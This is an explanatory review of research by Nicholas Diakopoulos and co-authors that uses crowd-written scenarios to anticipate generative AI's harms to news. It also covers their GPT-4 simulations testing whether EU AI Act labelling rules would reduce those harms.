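# Nicholas Diakopoulos and Colleagues on Anticipating Generative AI's Effects on News through Scenario Writing

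## Why ask people to write stories about AI and the news, and how was it done?

Generative AI is technology that makes new text, images, audio or video based on the content in its training data. Since 2023, Nicholas Diakopoulos, who works on communication and computing at Northwestern University, has been developing a way to anticipate how it may affect the news. He and a small group of co-authors ask people to write or judge short stories set about five years ahead. They sort the harms in the stories and test which policies people think would reduce them. They study the whole news environment, meaning everything involved in producing, distributing and consuming news.

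The project began with a survey that Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) reported in *Anticipating Impacts*. A journal version appeared in *AI and Ethics* in May 2024. Kimon Kieslich, the lead author, is a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, where Natali Helberger also works. Julia Barnett of Northwestern, who was not an author of that paper, led three later ones. She wrote the first, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), with Kieslich and Diakopoulos about a labelling law. The other two, from 2025 and 2026, are about policy measures that the public might want.

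### Who does the foreseeing?

Newsrooms took up generative AI quickly. In a 2023 industry survey that Kieslich and colleagues cite, 85 percent of the responding news organisations had already experimented with it. European lawmakers were drafting the AI Act at the time, and the draft refers repeatedly to "reasonably foreseeable risks". That standard only works if companies and regulators can spot harms before they happen, so someone has to try to anticipate them.

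Most earlier researchers who tried to anticipate AI's effects relied on published literature or expert opinion. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, for instance, compiled 21 risks of language models from scientific papers, civil society reports and newspaper articles. Irene Solaiman and colleagues held workshops with researchers, officials, and people from industry and civil society groups. Kieslich and colleagues call such methods top-down because the viewpoint comes from specialists, and they cite research showing that expert foresight is prone to bias. For example, an engineer may not think of how a fake photograph affects a schoolteacher in a small town.

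Their alternative draws on two older ideas. One is anticipatory governance, which means looking for a technology's possible social effects early, while people can still change its development and its rules. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a trade-off between acting in the earliest stages of research, when uncertainty is greatest, and acting later, when the technology has become entrenched. Kieslich and colleagues aim for the period in between, when people know enough about a technology to discuss it but its consequences remain open. Generative AI in the summer of 2023 fits that description fairly well.

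The other idea is participatory foresight, which means thinking about the future with the people affected as well as with experts. There are two arguments for it. The first is democratic. Civil Beat's *Experts Alone Can't Handle AI* (2023) cites a 2020 survey in which 64.6 percent of US adults wanted the public to have a say in how society applies science and technology. The second is that a wider group of people will notice more. This needs separate evidence, because people's wish to be heard doesn't show that they would notice more.

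### Why stories, and which kind?

The group uses "scenario" to mean a short story about a plausible future, with a setting, characters and a plot. Futures researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of scenario. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a chosen target. A forecast of newsroom employment in 2028 would be predictive. A story about a reporter whose editor replaces her with a text generator would be explorative, and a plan that works backwards from the goal of a newsroom with no such layoffs would be normative.

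Kieslich and colleagues chose explorative scenarios because these start from the present, extend it in several directions, and let policymakers test their strategies. They also don't require reliable probabilities or an agreed goal, which the writers could hardly have supplied. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), set out the types of uncertainty that arise when people build scenarios, so that readers could reason about the limits of the result.

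Scenario writing has drawbacks. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, quote the futures researcher Cynthia Selin's warning that "scenarios are always selective and political", however neutral their writers try to be. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, use the history of atomic technology to argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it emerges, so a scenario about AI also needs a scenario about the society around it. It is hard to fit both into a 300-word story.

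### Two forerunners

Diakopoulos first used the technique with Deborah Johnson, an emeritus professor of applied ethics at the University of Virginia. In Nieman Lab's *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (2019), they published seven fictional scenarios about deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. In one, Black voters in three states receive an email with a video in which the Rev. Al Sharpton appears to greet each of them by name. The email gives them the wrong polling place.

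Diakopoulos and Johnson (2019) expanded the set to eight in *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, an academic article that *New Media & Society* published in 2021. They used the stories to identify harms to voters, candidates and the integrity of elections, and discussed four kinds of response, including media literacy and verification.

The Nieman Lab article is also the closest Diakopoulos has come to a public statement on who should weigh such risks. In it, he and his coauthor ask platforms, journalists, developers and policymakers what should be done, and ask readers whether the stories are plausible. They also posted a public form, *Deepfake Election 2020 Scenarios Feedback*, for the answers. But the public was asked only to comment on stories that the two academics had already written.

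A scenario of this sort is hard to prove wrong, because Diakopoulos and Johnson claimed only that it was plausible. A prediction can fail when checked against events, as in the Knight First Amendment Institute's later *Don't Panic Yet*, which compared alarming predictions about AI and elections with what happened in the elections of 2023 and 2024. Claiming only plausibility is fair, but it leaves no obvious way to tell a good scenario from a merely vivid one.

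The second forerunner, *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022), used ratings, not stories, from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had read short descriptions of algorithms in use by US government bodies, rated how much each might harm society, and explained their ratings. Five workers assessed each algorithm. Barnett and Diakopoulos discarded explanations that gave no real reason and grouped the contents of the remaining 2,560 into 21 topics, using a statistical topic model and their own reading.

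One reviewer raised about 3 topics on average, two together raised 5, and five together raised 8.7. This is the best early evidence that more people notice more things, but it should be discounted somewhat. Three of the 21 topics record only whether the reviewer was positive, neutral or negative, and by Barnett and Diakopoulos's figures these make up roughly two of the 8.7. They conceded that they might have measured "potentially just cognitive volume" instead of a real diversity of thought. They also found that the workers tended to think on a smaller scale than the transformation of society. Every algorithm in the set was already in operation, so the exercise did not test early anticipation. Still, they saw no reason to believe that scientists, or any other group, have authoritative knowledge of the social good.

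### The 2023 survey, step by step

The new survey combined the two approaches by having the crowd write the stories. Kieslich and colleagues first tried the task in two workshops with more than 30 people, and then online with 30 residents of the Netherlands. The online testers had trouble imagining characters with unfamiliar jobs, so the researchers gave each group a main character who shared its role in the news: a news consumer, a content creator or a technology developer.

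They recruited 52 people for each group between August 3 and September 10, 2023, through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants. All lived in the EU and spoke fluent English. The group labels were loose. "Content creators" had at some time worked in journalism, marketing, communications or creative writing. "Technology developers" worked in information technology, whether or not they had built an AI system. Any EU resident could count as a news consumer. In a trial run, a flat fee of £11 attracted a disproportionate number of people from poorer member states, so the researchers sorted countries into three bands by average salary and recruited evenly from each.

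Participants read a short briefing on generative AI, then wrote a fictional scenario of about 300 words on how the technology could create "risks or negative impacts" for the news environment in five years. The researchers asked them to set the story in the society where they lived, draw on their own experience, and make it creative, specific, believable and plausible. They promised an extra £2 to the writers of the stories they judged to be in the top tenth. Participants could write in their native language, and the researchers translated those stories with DeepL. Two open questions followed, one on what could reduce the harm and who should act, the other on whether a legal duty to disclose the use of AI would change the story.

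Some of these choices influence the answers. The writers were asked only for harms, so the stories cannot show whether they expected more harm than good. The bonus depended on what three academics found plausible. Kieslich and colleagues say that their approach, unlike expert-led ones, gives people no framework of impacts beforehand, but the briefing listed inaccuracy, poor attribution and bias as known limitations of the technology. All three also appear among the harms in the stories, and the study's design gives no way to know whether the writers might have thought of them anyway.

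### From 156 stories to 119

Diakopoulos and colleagues worried that participants would have a chatbot write their stories. They disabled pasting into the text box and set a minimum of 1,000 characters, but participants could still retype a chatbot's answer from another window.

They then cut the collection twice. Twenty stories went because they had nothing to do with generative AI or the news. For the rest, the authors used four warning signs:

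- GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, gave a likelihood of 50 percent or more.
- The participant wrote the story in under 20 minutes.
- The participant read the instructions in under two minutes.
- The story resembled what ChatGPT had produced when the authors gave it the same task.

Any story with two or more signs was out, which removed another 17 and left 119.

This is a rough filter. Two of the four signs measure only speed, so someone who read and typed quickly could be excluded even if nothing in their prose suggested AI. The authors acknowledge that GPTZero is less accurate outside English. No one knows how many of the 17 were honest, or how many machine-written stories remained. News consumers lost the most stories, 17 of their 52, compared with 11 for content creators and 9 for developers. The cuts therefore removed about a third of the stories from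 the group with the least professional connection to the subject, the one participatory foresight is supposed to bring in.

Kieslich and Diakopoulos first independently coded the same 30 of the remaining stories, ten from each group, marking and labeling each passage that described a harm. They then merged their labels into one scheme, and Kieslich coded the other 89 stories alone, adding labels as new harms appeared. All three authors settled on the final list of ten themes and fifty specific types of harm over three long meetings. This is ordinary practice in qualitative research, but it doesn't measure how often two readers would label the same passage the same way.

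### How far does the sample reach?

Of the 119 writers, 106 were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. The average age in each group was between 30 and 35. Despite the salary bands, 46 of the writers came from just two countries, Poland and Portugal. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was mostly white and well educated, and suggest that later studies recruit marginalised communities directly or through workshops with interest groups.

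The term "large-scale" in the paper's title fits the amount of text better than the sample size. At the requested length, 119 stories come to about 36,000 words, which is a lot to code by hand, but 119 is a small sample for comparing groups of people. Diakopoulos and colleagues noticed, for example, that Polish participants brought Russia's war on Ukraine into their stories, which seems to support Virmajoki and Laakkonen's point about time and place, but they declined to compare countries systematically because the sample was too small. The same caution should apply to groups of 35, 41 and 43, yet the paper compares these throughout.

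How much say the writers had is a separate matter, and the group's own review of the field helps to place the survey. Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, for papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. From 555 records they kept 59. Such work has grown from about two papers a year before 2021 to 15 in 2024. The commonest aim, in 22 papers, was to gather people's needs and values; only ten papers set out mainly to anticipate threats. The authors also graded how much power participants had, on a scale they took from earlier work on AI design:

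| Level | What participants do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on prepared options | 21 |
| Include | Alter options that the researchers drafted | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Shape the whole process and decide its outcome | 5 |

The remaining three papers involved no participants at all. Non-experts alone wrote the scenarios in only a fifth of the 59. The 2023 survey appeared in a journal outside this library, but by these definitions it belongs under "collaborate": participants wrote every story, while the researchers chose the topic, the time span, the criteria and the labels. It is a thin sort of collaboration, though. Twelve of the 17 papers at that level used workshops, where people can respond to one another. The survey's participants each wrote alone, although Kieslich and colleagues themselves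 describe participatory foresight as a social dialogue. (The reviewers use scenarios in their own research and include some of it among the 59, so their counts are worth more than their praise for the method.)

Kieslich and colleagues conclude that their method complements expert-led work. None of the stories mentions AI's environmental impact, a standard item in expert assessments. The researchers attribute this partly to low public awareness and partly to their own instructions, which pointed people towards the media. They also concede that some stories may be technically or legally implausible, and recommend that experts or survey panels rate them for severity and likelihood. Those ratings matter for a regulator trying to apply the words "reasonably foreseeable". If a marketing copywriter in Poland can describe a harm in an online survey, a technology company will struggle to argue that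 nobody could have foreseen it, but the survey did not ask anyone to estimate how likely the harm is.

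## What harms did the writers foresee?

Kieslich and colleagues identified fifty types of impact in the 119 stories and grouped them into ten themes. Nine of the types came up in all three groups of writers: news consumers, content creators and technology developers.

| Impact theme | Impact types |
|---|---|
| Media quality | *errors*, *sensationalism*, *bias or lack of diversity*, loss of human touch, loss of credibility, clickbait, loss of journalistic integrity, reframing of stories, poor attribution, blurring of journalism and advertising, lack of fact-checking, lack of explainability, superficiality, over-personalisation, lack of ethics, lack of accountability |
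| Labor | *job loss*, unemployment, competition, loss of revenue, changing job roles |
| Political | *misinformation*, *political consequences*, manipulation, opinion monopoly |
| Trustworthiness | *difficulty telling fact from fiction*, mistrust, media fatigue, over-reliance on AI, information chaos |
| Social cohesion | *polarisation*, social divide, discrimination, dissatisfaction, real-world conflict |
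| Well-being | mental harm, physical harm, addiction, damage to reputation |
| Autonomy | loss of orientation, loss of control over AI, machine autonomy |
| Legal rights | copyright problems, legal action, limits on free expression, lack of regulation |
| Education | *lack of literacy*, loss of critical engagement |
| Security | hacking, weak cybersecurity |

The researchers analyzed the stories qualitatively and don't report how many contain each harm. They say only that media quality suffers in nearly every story, job loss is among the most common harms, and security rarely comes up. A longer row doesn't necessarily mean that a theme appears in more stories. Media quality has sixteen types partly because the researchers divided that theme more finely than the others.

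The entries also differ in kind. Job loss is a harm, a lack of fact-checking is a cause of harm, and a lawsuit may result from harm. "Job loss" and "unemployment" differ mainly in scale, since the first affects a character and the second a newsroom or a whole labor market. It would be a mistake to treat the table as fifty separate risks, each needing its own remedy.

### From cost-cutting to distrust

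In many of the stories, news organisations short of money turn to AI to cut costs or publish faster. Nobody checks the output properly, so errors and false reports get through. Readers then lose trust in the news, and society becomes more divided.

In one content creator's story, about a woman called Emily, news organisations rely more and more on AI-written articles to save money. Older outlets still check their facts but can't publish as fast as their rivals. Human journalists struggle to compete, in-depth investigations become rare, and the AI amplifies biased accounts that push people further apart.

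The writers were told to write a plot that leads to some impact, which gave them a reason to connect events like this. They would have drawn fewer links in a list of worries. The sequence is therefore good evidence of how people think these harms are connected, but much weaker evidence that one harm would lead to the next.

The stories about labor are mostly about individuals. In another creator's story, Marcos tries to keep working as he always has until "nobody called him anymore". A developer imagines a newsroom that fires every journalist who fails to learn the new tools. In other stories, people keep their jobs but the work changes. One reporter notices that his colleagues now care more about publishing first than about publishing solid news. Harms to labor and media quality are hard to separate here, since the pressure on the reporter also makes the reporting worse.

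In some stories, people spread false news deliberately, often during an election or a war, and the writers frequently blame right-wing or populist parties. A few writers describe older or less literate people as the most likely to be fooled. In other stories, false news spreads by accident. One consumer describes an AI system publishing a false report before anyone can verify it, which causes panic and moves global markets.

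In the trustworthiness theme, some characters stop believing the news altogether or stop following it, while others believe AI too readily. Some can't tell what to believe, such as a viewer who wonders how much of a broadcast is real and how much the AI has exaggerated for effect. One developer writes that the public has lost all trust in the media "for a good reason". If much of the news really is unreliable, distrust is a sensible response to that harm as well as a harm in itself.

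Kieslich and colleagues observe that writers mostly present damage to social cohesion, such as polarisation, as the result of other harms, particularly political and labor ones. In one consumer's story, an app called InfoSift keeps showing people views they already hold, until friends and families fall out. The researchers add that regulation covers such society-wide harms much less than it covers harms to individuals.

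### Malice, negligence and competitive pressure

The researchers also looked at who or what causes the harm. They borrowed a distinction from an article on the Volkswagen fraud case by Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson, Diakopoulos's co-author on deepfakes. An AI system has causal agency, meaning it can affect what happens but has no intentions. People have intentional agency, meaning they intend to do things and their actions have effects. Triadic agency combines the two, so people supply the intention and part of the effect, and the tool adds further effects. For instance, someone who uses an image generator to frame a rival supplies the motive and the instructions, while the generator makes a picture he could not have made himself.

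On this account, people are responsible even when the software does something nobody wanted. Some act out of malice. In one developer's story, Pedro is a cunning, bitter man who will use any means to get what he wants, and Artur faces sudden public outrage over seemingly overwhelming evidence, though he insists he is innocent. Others are negligent. In some stories, an organisation adopts AI to make news delivery more efficient and personal but fails to foresee that this will divide its audience.

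Some of the harms come from competitive pressure. In one scenario, a journalist called Alejandro knows that an AI tool may be very unreliable, and has to choose between using it for his article and doing slower research of his own. Characters like him mean no harm, but they often knowingly take the risk because they fear for their jobs or want to work faster. Blaming them alone seems unfair when a newsroom that refuses to cut corners may lose out to one that does.

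Kieslich and colleagues count these economic and moral dilemmas among their method's additions to earlier lists of AI risks, which concentrated on consumers and society. That is partly right, but the list that Solaiman and colleagues drew up from their expert workshops already had a heading for labor. The stories add an account of why a decent person might contribute to the harm. The framework is less helpful for the few stories about machine autonomy or loss of control over AI, where it is harder to find a human intention that explains the outcome.

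### How the three groups differed

According to Kieslich and colleagues, consumers wrote more about well-being and trust, creators about media quality, and developers about security. They attribute these differences to the writers' roles, with consumers imagining using the technology, creators imagining what it would do to their craft, and developers thinking about how to build safe systems.

The consumer result looks the firmest. Consumers raised four of the five trust types and all four types of harm to well-being, including mental harm, which the researchers marked in neither of the other groups' stories. The creator result is less clear-cut, because creators raised twelve of the sixteen media quality types but developers raised eleven, and consumers seven. Kieslich and colleagues may well be right that the creators' stories were richer on the subject, but these counts can't confirm it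 because they don't measure detail.

The claim about security is the least reliable. Hacking appears only in developers' stories, but weak cybersecurity appears only in consumers'. The one story the researchers quote under this theme is by a consumer, and in it criminals linked to former journalists hack a radio station.

Consumers raised 33 of the fifty types of harm, developers 30 and creators 26, even though the consumer group was the smallest after the researchers filtered the stories. This is some support for asking lay stakeholders, meaning people affected by a technology who have no professional link to it. The support is weak because twenty types appear in only one group and a single story is enough to put a type on the list, so another 119 writers could easily produce a different pattern.

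### Benefits and environmental costs

The 2023 survey asked only for harms, and a later study gives some idea of how much that mattered. In *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) asked 100 people to write about how generative AI could affect the resolution of legal conflicts in five years. Half lived in the EU and half in the US, and half of each group were legal professionals. The task left open whether the effects would be good or bad.

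The researchers sorted the results into five categories of risk and four of benefit, and counted each category at most once per story. Across the four groups, they found 101 mentions of risk and 89 of benefit. The benefits were lower costs, greater efficiency, fairer treatment and better legal work. In one story, Manuel wins a lawsuit without a lawyer because an AI system wrote his argument. In another, an AI summary understates what happened to an asylum seeker, a paralegal trusts it, and the authorities reject her claim. The stories often describe AI making legal work better or worse, sometimes for the same task.

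A neutral question about the news might still not have produced an even balance of harms and benefits. EU citizens, the group in the legal study most like the news consumers of 2023, mentioned benefits only 14 times, compared with 23 to 27 times in each of the other groups. Legal advice is also more expensive than news, so cheap AI has a more obvious appeal there.

Generative AI also has benefits for news. Mattis and de Vreese (2025), in *Breaking the News?*, reviewed 127 publications on generative AI and journalism and found that journalists often hope it will speed up their existing work and leave more time for meaningful tasks. News organisations already use it to translate articles for foreign readers and to summarise long documents. It could also turn text into audio for people with impaired sight. A regulator deciding whether to restrict any of these uses would need to know what readers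 could lose, and couldn't learn that from the 2023 stories.

Environmental harms are also missing from the 2023 stories, and energy use came up only as a minor point in the legal study. News coverage neglects them too. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, from outlets in 27 countries. Only 1.86 percent of the articles dealt with environmental risks, while 50.6 percent dealt with what the researchers call societal risks, a category that includes lost jobs and political deception. A language model did the sorting, and in a check of 1,060 items it put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category, so the 1.86 percent is approximate, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

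Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles and deception or manipulation in 18.5 percent, so all three groups of writers may have worried about jobs and false news because they had read the same coverage. Kieslich and colleagues say the groups' agreement isn't surprising, given how much public debate there was on both subjects. The less familiar worries, such as readers no longer being able to tell journalism from advertising, are probably better evidence that the writers were drawing on their own experience.

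### Could a language model have produced the same list?

In early 2024, Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write ten stories on each of the ten themes, giving it only the themes' names. Two of the researchers then checked which of the fifty types appeared.

The model's stories concentrated on a few harms. Of its ten well-being stories, nine involved mental harm, two involved addiction, two involved reputation, and none involved physical harm. All ten autonomy stories were about machine autonomy. The labor stories were largely about unemployment and job loss, with little on changing roles or lost revenue. At least twelve of the fifty types of harm never appeared under their own theme, including copyright problems, discrimination and poor attribution. Trustworthiness was the only theme for which the model covered every type.

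The comparison favors the human writers, however. The fifty types came from their stories, so they cover all fifty by definition, while anything new from the model didn't count. For example, its legal stories were mostly about privacy, a reasonable worry that isn't among the fifty types. The model also wrote ten stories per theme from one fixed prompt, whereas the human list pools the ideas of 119 people. The result shows that a 2024 model was repetitive when given a bare heading, not that people have more foresight, and it may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

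Barnett and colleagues responded by naming each specific type in the prompt. The prompts in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) still do this. Researchers in this line of work use the model to illustrate harms that people have already identified, and don't rely on it to find them.

Diakopoulos and Kieslich have also tried to widen the range of negative effects a model can generate by training it on news. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) collected 91,930 articles about AI from 30 countries and extracted the negative effects they described. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these effects, then gave it and GPT-4 the same 514 descriptions of AI technologies and asked for one negative effect of each. For driverless cars, GPT-4's answer was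 the loss of driving jobs, while the news-trained model's was that the cars might be less cautious than human drivers and cause more accidents. Nearly a quarter of GPT-4's answers were about economic effects, compared with a tenth of the effects in the articles, and none of its answers were about the safety of autonomous systems.

The small model covered more categories, but some only barely. Under 1 percent of its answers concerned problems with AI-generated content, the subject closest to the news scenarios. About 9 percent of its outputs weren't negative effects, a mistake GPT-4 never made. The researchers also drew their categories from news coverage, so a model trained on news coverage was likely to match them better. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will miss harms that the press overlooks, such as people's loss of agency, which appears in the research literature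 but was missing from their news data. The press also rarely covers AI's environmental harms, so training on news would probably not fill that gap either.

### How the stories compare with evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the stories are set in 2028, which hasn't arrived, and they aren't predictions. But we can already ask whether the individual steps in them have begun to happen.

Mattis and de Vreese identify four risks much like those in the stories: loss of editorial control, falling journalistic quality, greater economic pressure and declining trust. They say that many of these are "only beginning to materialize". Their agreement with the scenario writers is encouraging but not fully independent, since Mattis and de Vreese work at the same university as Kieslich and Helberger and have published with Kieslich.

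The early steps toward misinformation that the stories describe are already happening. Mattis and de Vreese cite a 2025 BBC report in which half of the answers that language models gave had problems, and 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC news contained factual errors. They also cite 2024 research that found journalists publishing AI-written articles with only very minor edits, much as in the stories. But the German tabloid *Express.de*, which automates more than 5 percent of its stories, still has a person review all of them. These findings do not measure how much false news reaches the public because of AI, which Mattis and de Vreese say researchers still need to quantify, or how it affects the people who see it.

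*The Authenticity Challenge*, a 2026 essay that follows up their review, notes that the industry mostly presents AI as a way to free journalists for better work, but leaves open whether that will happen. AI may also threaten newsroom jobs in a different way from the one Marcos faces. Chatbots and AI summaries can answer readers' questions directly, so fewer people may click through from a search engine to a news site. A newspaper could then lose income and cut staff without replacing any reporters with machines. The list of fifty types includes "loss of revenue" but has no separate entry for this.

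Surveys in various countries find that people are generally concerned about AI in journalism. In a survey of 6,961 people that the 2026 essay describes, respondents put human involvement among the most important signs of authentic journalism, which fits the writers' worry about losing the human touch. The most interesting difference between the evidence and the stories is in why people lose trust. In the typical story, they lose it because AI has misled them, but in experiments they tend to report less trust once a news organisation tells them that it used AI, which can happen even when the article is accurate.

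Researchers will also find it hard to tell how much of any decline is due to AI, because falling trust, news avoidance and failing business models were troubling journalism before generative AI arrived. A writer can make AI the cause of all three in a 300-word scenario, but a researcher studying a newspaper that closes in 2028 will have to separate AI's effects from those of other causes.

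## Would labelling AI-made content reduce those harms?

Many of the harms in the 2023 stories depend on people not knowing that AI made what they read or watch. An obvious remedy is to tell them, and EU law now requires this in some cases. Diakopoulos and his co-authors tested the idea twice, with a question in the 2023 survey and a 2024 study of stories written by GPT-4.

### What the law requires

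The duty, known as a transparency obligation, is in Article 50 of the AI Act (Article 52 in the 2023 draft). It applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them professionally. These are the rules that matter most for news:

- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI.
- Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, in a form that software can detect.
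- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The rule on text has a large exception. A publisher needs no label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the Commission's guidelines require substantive human review, not just a cursory check. Staff at the German tabloid *Express.de* review every automated story, so it could probably publish those stories without a label. Its readers won't learn much from the providers' marks either, unless a platform or browser detects them and displays a notice.

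Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks, so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. All of these duties now apply. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

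In June 2026 the European Commission also published a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts. One section covers providers' marks and the other covers deployers' labels, with an optional EU icon. The Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

It's a little unclear how much protection a company gets from signing the code. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) describes the code as a source of "legal certainty". But the regulation that granted the four-month delay describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and signing one doesn't create a presumption that a company complies.

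### What the 2023 writers expected

After finishing their stories, the participants in the 2023 survey read that anyone using generative AI would have to disclose it clearly and visibly, for instance with a label. They then wrote at least 50 words on whether this would change their scenario. Kieslich and colleagues sorted the replies into seven categories, and most fell into these three:

| Expected effect | Content creators | Technology developers | News consumers |
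|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13 (34%) | 17 (44%) | 13 (39%) |
| Partial or conditional | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) | 9 (27%) |
| None | 11 (29%) | 7 (18%) | 5 (15%) |

The other participants were unsure, expected only a small effect, thought the plot would change but end the same way, or found the rule irrelevant to their story.

"High" was the most common answer in every group, though never a majority. Kieslich and colleagues add that creators were somewhat more sceptical than the others. They may be right, but judging by the percentages, creators gave only 38 answers, and the gap with developers would have disappeared if four of the sceptics had answered differently.

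People who expected labels to have a large effect were mostly thinking of fake news. They thought a label would prompt readers to judge a piece more carefully, and some wrote that the events in their story would never have happened with labels. The sceptics thought that readers would overlook the labels or not care about them, that nobody could enforce the rule, and that malicious actors would ignore it. Some of those who expected a partial effect compared labels to the warnings on cigarette packs, which work on some people while others get used to them. Others pointed out that AI would still be cheaper and faster than writing.

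Cost matters because so many of the stories are about work. A label can stop a reader from mistaking a machine's article for a journalist's, but it doesn't lower the cost of employing a journalist. Marcos, the creator whose clients stop calling, would benefit only if audiences preferred human work once they could identify it, and would pay for it.

The survey also described a stricter rule than the one the EU adopted. Participants read about a duty to disclose any use of generative AI in creating content, with no exception for text that an editor has reviewed. Their answers are evidence of what people expected from universal labelling, and they might well have expected less from Article 50 as it now stands.

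### How GPT-4 rewrote the stories

In the survey, each writer judged the rule against a single story of their own. Barnett and colleagues wanted to compare its effect across the whole list of harms, and proceeded as follows:

1. They asked GPT-4 for a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, illustrating one of the fifty impact types. The prompt told the model not to offer any solution.
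2. They gave the model the text of Article 50 and asked it to rewrite the story as if that law had been enacted. The prompt again ruled out solutions, along with any closing comment on whether the law worked. They made three of these scenario pairs for each impact type.
3. Two of the authors independently checked whether the stories showed the intended harm. Eleven impact types failed, which left 39 types and 117 pairs.
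4. They recruited 234 US residents, who each rated three pairs, so that six people read every pair. Half of the six saw the rewritten version first.

The raters scored each version from 1 to 5 for severity (how bad the harm was) and magnitude (how many people it could affect). They also rated its plausibility and how specific the harm was to vulnerable people.

Average severity fell by 0.38, from 3.66 to 3.27 after rounding, and average magnitude fell by 0.23 from 3.79. Both changes were statistically significant. Severity fell in only 40 percent of the scenarios, however, so in most of them the raters saw no improvement. The results for severity varied a good deal by theme:

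| Impact theme | Impact types rated | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | 1 | 3.78 | 2.89 | −0.89* |
| Autonomy | 2 | 3.78 | 3.06 | −0.72* |
| Labor | 5 | 3.83 | 3.20 | −0.63* |
| Political | 4 | 4.08 | 3.53 | −0.56* |
| Well-being | 2 | 3.94 | 3.50 | −0.44* |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | 3.44 | 3.09 | −0.36* |
| Media quality | 12 | 3.59 | 3.25 | −0.34* |
| Security | 2 | 3.67 | 3.56 | −0.11 |
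| Social cohesion | 4 | 3.33 | 3.28 | −0.06 |
| Education | 2 | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.05 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level or better.

The top theme, legal rights, has the least evidence behind it. It covers only three pairs of stories, all about copyright, because that was the only legal harm GPT-4 successfully illustrated. With six raters per pair, there should be 18 ratings, but every copyright average is a whole number of ninths, and the reported significance level also fits nine ratings better than 18. The averages for the other impact types similarly fit eight, nine or ten ratings each. The overall fall in severity would still hold, but the figures for individual harms look even less certain than the description of the study suggests.

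Media fatigue is the only harm that Barnett and colleagues think the law might make worse. Its severity rose by 0.22, and they suggest that labels give tired readers one more thing to process. The explanation is sensible, but the rise wasn't significant. Severity also rose by 0.22 for errors and by 0.25 for sensationalism, which the explanation fits much less well, and all three changes could easily be noise.

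### What the raters were judging

One misinformation pair shows the main difficulty with this method. In the original story, an AI news generator invents a political scandal, the report spreads widely, and the candidate drops out of the race. In the rewritten version, the report carries an "AI-generated" tag, and news consumers all pay attention to human fact-checkers who point out the falsehoods. Across the three misinformation pairs, average severity fell from 4.56 to 3.78.

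The second story is clearly less bad, but Article 50 is responsible for only part of the difference. The law requires the tag, but it doesn't supply fact-checkers or make anyone listen to them, and whoever is behind an invented scandal may not attach the tag. The 2023 writers disagreed about these points. GPT-4 wrote a story in which they all turned out in the law's favor, despite the instruction to avoid solutions, and the raters then judged the world it described.

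The same thing happens in a story about Mary, a reader stuck in a partisan echo chamber. After the law takes effect, the labels lead her to question what she reads and look for human-written articles with opposing arguments. Severity fell by two points, one of the largest improvements in the study. If Mary had ignored the labels, as several of the 2023 writers would have predicted, the law would not have helped her.

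GPT-4 could also get the law wrong. In a pair of stories about errors, a journalism graduate works for an outlet whose AI reports a thriving job market while her brother can't find work. In the rewritten version, she trusts articles tagged "AI-generated" because she believes the tag means a human has reviewed them. This is nearly the reverse of Article 50, under which human review is a reason for a publisher to leave the label off. A real reader could make the same mistake, but nothing in the story shows the raters that she is wrong.

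It would also have helped if Barnett and colleagues had asked GPT-4 to rewrite the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on parking. If severity had fallen then too, some of the 0.38 would be due to the rewriting itself. A model told about a new law after writing a bleak story may tend to make things a bit better, whatever the law is.

Agreement between the raters was also very low. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* reports an average of 0.07, with a range from 0.03 to 0.19. On measures of this kind, 1 usually means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Because each person rated both versions, someone who finds everything severe can still notice an improvement, so the low agreement is less of a problem for the overall result than for claims about any single harm.

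Barnett and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms. They present the scores as perceptions of the law's effect, and the 2026 paper refers to "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation". They also acknowledge that they tested an EU law in American stories with American raters. They justify this by saying that Article 50 is a specific version of general ideas about labelling, which also appeared in draft US legislation.

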